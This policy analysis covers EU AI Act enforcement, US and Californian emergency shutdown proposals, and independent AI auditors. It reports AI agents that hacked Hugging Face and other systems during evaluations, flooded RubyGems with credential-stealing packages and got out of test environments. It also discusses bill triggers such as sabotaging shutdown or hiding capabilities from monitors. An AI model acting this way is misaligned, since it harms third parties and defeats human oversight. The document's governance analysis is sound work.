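Article 94 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya's edition) gives AI developers the same *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) that other companies have under EU market surveillance rules. Officials must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

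Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions, as long as they do not show them to the developer.

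According to Recital 169, in the same Mishcon de Reya edition, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission makes under the Act. It can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines, so an appeal carries some risk.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court because Articles 92 and 101, which authorise the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, do not mention interim measures.

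### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the method open. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Christoph, writing in May 2026, names Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed.

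Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few people can do this testing.

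Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in Europe, so officials get information without having to demand it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Code expects the results to cover the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to draw out everything it can do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must also assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework, which helps an examiner decide whom to interview.

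In return, the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust". It says it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But LawAI notes that the Code binds neither companies nor courts, so a judge could find that a signatory had followed it and still broken the Act.

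### Enforcement since August 2026

Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission first, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission opened confidential channels for employees and users to report illegal conduct.

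The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests, probably on 24 August, the date Andreas Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

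One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies lost the benefit of a quiet start by staying away from the talks.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the EU, reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a recipient because, as Mondaq explains, companies need not answer a "simple" request about AI systems (products such as chatbots). Article 91 does oblige them to supply the information when the request is about the underlying models.

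On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and noted that the requests alone did not establish a breach. Three days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation into the hacking incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the requests matches the August letters on safety, so the requests are probably those letters.

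The AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. Risto Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. No ordered evaluation, binding commitment or fine had become public by early December. The Commission has shown that it will ask questions, but nobody yet knows how it will use its stronger powers.

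### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The outcome of the hacking cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about what it covers. The Act generally covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market. The main model in OpenAI's attack on the AI company Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, during the incident.

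The duty to report incidents raises a second difficulty. The Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, so a cybersecurity breach that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. LawAI defends the wider reading because the duty exists so that regulators learn about systemic risks, and European courts interpret a rule in light of its purpose.

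OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported only one of the two. It suggests that the AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. This would reward candour while still letting officials act on a real danger.

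### Predictable powers

A developer in Europe can find out in advance what officials may ask for, what procedure they must normally follow and how much a refusal could cost. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026. In an ordinary European case, it would have been told the exact grounds and had at least ten working days to answer, instead of about four and a half hours. Even in an emergency, the Commission would have had to identify a rule the company appeared to have broken.

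The early steps are also mild enough to be credible, like those at the base of the enforcement pyramid. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of the law's duties taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X and then other platforms. None of those cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously.

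Customers also have a small part in the process. If a business that builds on a model has prompted proceedings for a fine, the Commission must let it comment before closing them without imposing a fine. The American negotiations in June had no such step for the companies that lost access to Fable 5.

A developer knows that it will get reasons for the withdrawal of a model, but it cannot easily tell how dangerous the model has to be before withdrawal becomes "necessary and appropriate". The first decisions and court rulings would have to settle that.

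### Slow procedures and few staff

The AI Office was still reviewing replies seven weeks after it sent its first requests. An evaluation, a dialogue and a response period could add months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Binding commitments could cover later models. Officials could also use the emergency power to act faster, but only once they know about a danger, and a developer can delay that by answering each letter on the last permitted day.

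Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in late July. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office as a whole, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's workload has also grown to include overseeing products that a developer builds on its own model. In those cases, its staff can inspect premises and interview people.

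Defenders can point out that developers do much of the work, since the law requires them to produce the documents and run the tests. The Commission can also hire outside experts and draw on its 60-member scientific panel. This helps less than it might, because the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for one. A small office can check a few cases well, and developers will be more careful if they believe theirs could be among them.

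### Developers that delay or skip the European market

The Act applies largely to models on the EU market, so a developer can weaken the Commission's position by keeping a model out. It might launch in the United States first and in Europe months later, or give its most dangerous model only to selected American partners, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. The Commission can restrict sales of a model in Europe, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to make a developer offer one there. If Europeans want the model badly, the developer can ask for gentler treatment in return for launching it.

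Keeping a model out of the EU market also costs the developer its European revenue from that model. LawAI cites an argument that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement begins only at launch. On that view, a developer that delays the launch also delays the Commission's questions, but it must still have tested the model properly. The argument does not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell in Europe, even if the model's agents later break into a European company's systems.

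The American government can also affect the bargain. AP notes that earlier European fines on American technology companies angered President Trump, and most of the companies that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. American and European orders could also conflict. Under the directive of 12 June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let the Commission's foreign examiners use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Commission could not yet demand access then, but if it does so during a future American suspension, the developer may be unable to obey both orders. The July regulation has no rule for that case.

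## The case for emergency shutdown orders: proposals in the United States and Britain

American supporters of emergency shutdown powers want officials to be able to order a stop at once and hear the developer's objections afterwards, whereas the European Commission normally has to hear a developer before it restricts a model. Their main proposals are a House bill and a set of recommendations in California. A Senate bill would instead leave the decision to the developer. None of these had become law by late November 2026. In Britain, too, an emergency power exists only as a proposed amendment.

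### SB 1047 and the duty to be able to stop

California's legislature passed a narrower measure, SB 1047, in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, as the bill was formally titled, would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." This meant halting the model's training and stopping every copy and modified version the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol describing when they would shut a model down, so the bill left that decision largely to them.

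Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were, and could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents also disliked the new liability for harm caused by AI, the requirement to build in shutdown capabilities, and a rule that cloud providers check who their customers are.

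A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports. While lawmakers were still amending it, an analysis for the California Assembly explained that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not make them keep that ability.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 "lacks emergency response". It also argues that a federal law should let an agency adjust which models and developers are covered, because Congress can take years to amend a statute.

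### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide an emergency power and regular updates to its coverage. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. A company would be covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others, for instance through a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

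The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure.

Read literally, the revenue test would not cover a model released in January, even if its developer earned billions from older models, because the new model earned nothing in the previous year. The Secretary could probably close this gap in the yearly update, but until then a developer could argue that its newest and most capable model was exempt.

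A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing answers or taking actions;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, but would not have to adopt them. The binding rule is due within 90 days, while the agency has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies might therefore have to build the shutdown capability before seeing those standards.

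### What would trigger an order

Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes any of these events:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
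- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include loosening its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

All of these must happen outside red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and outside other structured testing.

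*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the power covers a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower and allows an order only after an incident has occurred. Officials could not issue one just because they expected a model to be dangerous, however good their evidence was. They could still act before anyone was hurt if a system had hidden something from its monitors or begun to pursue a goal of its own. The FRONTIER Act, the other pending House bill, would not require an incident.

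### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The measures would have to be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy", so the Secretary might require a company to suspend a few accounts in one case and to stop the whole system in another.

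The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, which investigators could then examine. It would also have to tell users and operators how the order might affect them and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance itself and report to Congress on the incident, the Secretary's determination and each action it had ordered.

If the Secretary orders a model offline at noon on a Monday, the developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the request fails if the Secretary does not. The order stays in force throughout, so the developer could lose a week of service before getting a reply.

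The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and does not specify whether the order stays in force during the case. A developer that wanted its model back before the court ruled would have to persuade the judges to suspend the order.

A company that failed to maintain the required shutdown ability could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, and one that violated the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose either fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which makes fines a slow remedy for open defiance. It may be faster to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could go to federal court even before a violation occurred. Small violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within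 30 days of discovery.

### A button that the company controls

Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. It therefore has more in common with SB 1047 than with the AI Kill Switch Act.

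Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected because he feared that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Paul's objection prevented the bill from passing by the faster route, but it could still go through the ordinary process.

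The two men may have had different products in mind. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) describes the bill as covering companies' "superintelligent" models, a scope that would exclude prescription software. The House bill avoids much of this argument by setting thresholds for computing cost and revenue, although it could still apply to a product that incorporates a covered model.

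### California's proposed power

Two days after the Senate exchange, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies and people who had apparently tried to use AI to create bioweapons. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including whether to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent body keep verifying that it works. The order itself did not give anyone the power to shut down a model.

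Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom had not settled on a definition of a kill switch. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes him as saying that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

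The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. According to Random Lengths News, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office, and Hadfield works on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.

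The report recommends that the developer act first. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026), the state would intervene only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not contain it. Developers would agree in advance with their cloud providers on containment procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent examiners would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

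If the developer failed to act, state officials could order a halt. They would need "compelling" evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately and remain in force during court review, unless the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it temporarily.

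Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. They would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, a requirement the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and revise the state's safety guidance.

Besides the emergency power, the report recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Limits on recursive self-improvement could slow a company's research for months or years, whereas an emergency order would end with the emergency.

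The recommendations are not binding. CalMatters reports that state legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

| Proposal and status | Trigger | Who decides | Review and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: House bill, in committee in late November 2026 | A covered incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
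| AI Emergency Button Act: Senate bill, fast-track request blocked in September 2026 | The company's own judgement that a system has become uncontrollable | The company | No government order to challenge |
| California's recommendations: not binding | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | State officials, if the developer fails to act | Court review while the order stays in force; penalties for the legislature to set |

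### The proposals and the events of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June based on Amazon's report. The bill excludes structured testing, and Amazon's researchers were testing the model, which did what they asked. An official might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended, but that would stretch a definition written mainly for systems that act against instructions. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the technique. That use would more clearly have qualified if it had caused $100 million in damage or 10 deaths.

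California's test would have been hard to meet too. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. If the legislature kept that definition, a technique whose results weaker models could reproduce would fall well short of it. Even if officials had secret evidence of a much greater danger, the rule about using the least restrictive measure would have favored blocking the technique or switching off some coding functions before withdrawing the model from everyone.

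For people who think the government overreacted in June, this is an advantage of the proposals. Those who think officials were right to act before anyone was hurt would want a broader trigger, closer to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to what the sponsors had in mind. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, presents the bill as following from that incident and calls it a commonsense safeguard. Yet the attack began in an internal evaluation. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the testing exemption ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the main model involved was not available to customers. In California, Newsom's order asked for a definition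 of reportable incidents that would cover recent losses of control.

The House bill allows 15 days to report an incident, which is long for an incident that could justify an emergency order. Officials might have to find out about it from the victim or the press, and if they learn of it two weeks late, an emergency power is of little use. California's report recommends cutting the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

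### Why supporters want a power to order

A developer might keep a dangerous model running without being reckless or dishonest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, it sees a 2 percent chance of its model causing $50 billion in damage over the next week. The company would be legally liable for at most $5 billion, and suspending the model for the week would cost it $300 million. The total expected damage is $1 billion, so the company should suspend the model. But its own expected loss is only $100 million, so carrying on is cheaper for it. The developer and the public would want different things even with perfect information, and an order could resolve the conflict in the public's favour.

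Lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the damage it causes, but usually only after the damage is done. In the week that Newsom released the California report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out. A judgment might make developers more careful, but it will not undo the attacks, and a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it.

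The evidence that developers would refuse to stop is thin. The only prominent dispute was between Anthropic and the White House in June, and the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused anything. The company complied within hours of receiving a legal order. Supporters do not need a history of refusals, since one could be enough, but nobody has yet clearly observed one.

Supporters of shutdown orders have better evidence that existing law is a poor substitute. A developer that could check its users' nationality could obey a directive like the June one and still serve every American customer. Such a restriction is also badly suited to an agent that has started attacking other computers, because the danger comes from what the model is doing, regardless of who is using it.

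A dedicated statute would also protect developers from some of what happened to Anthropic. The House bill would make officials consult other departments first and explain their decision to Congress, and California's recommendations would limit how severe an order could be and how long it could last. Either scheme might not prevent a bad order, but it would give a court a clearer standard for judging one.

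This argument depends on a new statute replacing improvised orders, which neither proposal guarantees. The AI Kill Switch Act would not repeal the export-control powers that Lutnick used, so an administration that could not establish a covered incident might try them again. Supporters who want to prevent this would also need Congress to limit those powers.

### What developers have asked for

Even after losing its own models, Anthropic wanted a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases. OpenAI also supported statutory powers in a policy blueprint it published in June 2026.

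A developer can support a power to block releases without supporting emergency shutdowns. A delayed release means lost time for the developer, but shutting down a running model also cuts off customers who depend on it. After California's report appeared, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the conversation move forward. He singled out the independent evaluation of models rather than the shutdown power.

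Companies also have reason to want a statute, because it would bind their competitors and make it easier to predict what officials might do. Because OpenAI wants a national standard to override state laws, it could support a federal power while opposing California's.

Requiring developers to be able to stop their systems may add little burden for the largest ones, which are already working on it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, although no single button can switch off a system that runs across many computers. Letting an official decide when a company must use those brakes would be a larger concession.

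### What the two sides would still negotiate

The AI Kill Switch Act has no test for lifting an order, so a developer whose model was offline would have to find out what repair would satisfy the Secretary, much as Anthropic did in June. The developer could propose a repair in its request for reconsideration, but it would have only 48 hours to prepare the request. Because an order must be proportionate, the two sides could also negotiate before it was issued. A developer could, for instance, offer to disable the model's access to outside tools and argue that this made a full shutdown unnecessary.

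Under California's recommendations, the developer and the state would instead bargain over questions such as how many hours the developer gets to contain a problem before officials conclude that it has failed. The developer would know better than anyone whether a measure narrower than a shutdown would work, but it would have a reason to claim that one would. The containment procedures could settle part of this in advance. If the two sides had already agreed on which functions to switch off for each kind of threat, and examiners had tested the result, officials would have less need to trust the developer's claims during an emergency.

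The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the government relying almost entirely on persuasion. If it had been in force on 12 June, Amodei would have had a shutdown switch and the final say over whether to use it. His three calls with officials might have gone much as they did, with the government still looking for another law to use if he refused.

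## The case for independent verifiers between company and state

Developers deal directly with the state under voluntary testing, European supervision and emergency orders. Some proposals would instead have a private examiner inspect the developer while the state supervises the examiner. In September 2026, California became the first U.S. state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Its laws partly resemble two earlier proposals but omit the features that would do most to get developers to take part.

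### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They begin with two faults in existing AI regulation. The first is a lack of technical detail. No law defines "robust" or "explainable" AI nearly as precisely as Canada's toy rules define an unacceptably flammable doll. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

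The second fault is that governments hope industry standards bodies, which do not answer to voters, will supply the detail. Engineers can write boiler standards without a vote because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes an AI system fair or how much risk is acceptable.

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulator would choose its methods, which might include written rules, monitoring software or tests, and the government could authorise it to collect fines. Developers could switch regulators to get a cheaper or more efficient service. In theory they could not switch to a lenient one, because a regulator that failed to achieve the government's outcomes could lose its licence.

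One proposed example is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. Experts then judge the companies that apply for a license against a general principle, such as whether their tests justify high confidence that attackers could not use a model to make listed toxins. The experts keep re-examining the testing companies, and over time they add requirements or specific measurements that spell out the principle. A developer could negotiate price and method with several testers, but not how safe its model had to be.

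The same private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then satisfy several governments with one examination, even if they could not agree on a common rule.

Frontier AI may be too small an industry for this to work well. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. They also expect a government to find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but only a handful build the most capable models. The government would have about as many regulators to supervise as developers, and would still need its own technical experts to do it.

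### Certification in return for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) draws on Hadfield and Clark but would make participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Each body would audit its member companies once a year and certify those that met its standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a rule written for particular models can soon be out of date.

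In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that American law already treats other basic technologies this way, and gives the example that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise set the first real safety standards through individual lawsuits.

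The comparison with telephones is questionable because AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, while telephone companies don't train their networks to refuse criminals. Ball would presumably reply that certifiers can demand such safeguards. He lists resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit use among the practices oversight should encourage. People injured through misuse would still lose their claim to compensation if the developer was careless but not grossly careless.

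Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every company the certifier covers should lose its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the penalty has the same weakness as the threat of a full shutdown. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits over one company's failure, and the developers would know this.

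### What a developer can tell a verifier

A verifier could make developers more candid by limiting what reaches the state, which would weaken the ratchet effect. Suppose a developer has built a filter that blocks a class of hacking requests and costs much less than officials would guess. The developer could give the design, the test logs and the cost to a verifier whose contract forbids it to pass them on. The verifier tells the state that the model meets the standard for hacking risk as long as the filter stays on. Officials learn enough to decide, but not how cheaply the company could meet a stricter rule.

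The arrangement also reduces the number of government offices that hold trade secrets. Ball adds that competitors who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, so a third party could pass it between them. Because the verifier would both keep a developer's secrets and pass safety information to its rivals, the developer would want to know in advance which of its discoveries could be shared.

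Confidentiality needs an exception for serious danger. Few people would want a verifier to stay silent if it found that a company's agents were escaping their test environment. If verifiers had to report such findings, the developer would still have a reason to hide its worst problems, as it does now. But the developer could be open about milder flaws, as long as the law defined the exception narrowly enough for it to know which findings would be reported.

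A trusted verifier might have shortened the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic eventually reported that much weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, but that evidence came from the company whose product was at stake. A verifier that already had access could have run the same comparison within days and given the result to both sides. To settle the officials' more serious claims, it would also have needed clearance to read the National Security Agency's assessment.

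### California's laws on auditors and verifiers

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, according to Mondaq's summary.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out "covered" AI audits in California to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. Covered audits examine the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

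The law also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor must turn down the work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It cannot evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. Each report must describe the audit's limits, the faults found and how to correct them. The auditor must keep the records for at least ten years.

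SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. To become one, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. It must then report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. As Mondaq describes them, these reports would cover the verifier more than any developer's models, so the state would not automatically receive the findings that make a verifier useful in bargaining.

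SB 813 offers a much weaker legal benefit than Ball proposed. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $40 million a year, and an audit costs $15 million. Under Ball's plan, the audit would remove the whole $40 million, so the developer would join. If an audit under SB 813 reduced the expected cost by a quarter, it would save only $10 million, and the developer would need another reason to pay for it, such as reassuring customers or investors.

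Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward parts of the timetable. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether developers will volunteer or whether courts will give much weight to an audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Also in September 2026, Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with continuing access, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such an evaluator could watch a company decide whether to release a model, instead of reconstructing the decision afterwards from documents, and would depend less on a short testing period before launch. Both pledges were voluntary, but Newsom asked in his order for advice on whether IVOs could work on site at frontier developers,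 which could eventually give embedding a basis in state law.

American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Plant owners must give them office space and the same access as regular employees. The commission employs the inspectors and moves them to another site after at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Owners pay much of the cost through fees, but they cannot choose their inspector or withhold payment because they dislike a finding.

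Resident inspectors at nuclear plants report to an agency that can order a reactor to shut down. A private evaluator inside an AI company would have only the powers that its contract or a future law provided. If the company had invited the evaluator voluntarily, it could decline to renew the arrangement. The nuclear example is good evidence that permanent inspection inside a hazardous business is practical, but weaker evidence that evaluators chosen by the business will stay independent.

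### When the company chooses its examiner

An examiner that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Under such pressure, even an honest examiner might accept a shorter test or describe an ambiguous result more gently, without writing anything false.

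Hadfield and Clark draw warnings from two other industries in which the public relied on private parties' work and the government did too little to check it. Credit rating agencies misjudged the investments behind the 2008 financial crisis, while the law shielded them from liability for errors and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

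Supporters of private verification have suggested several safeguards. Hadfield and Clark expect competing regulators to expose one another's cheating, and would have the government revoke the licences of those that skimp. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. His measures would reduce certifiers' ties to the industry, but developers would still choose their certifier.

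### A trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had been required since 1996 to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

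The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. Yet plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, when one at a typical textile plant should have cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

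The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly left 240 plants under the old system and placed 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
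- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

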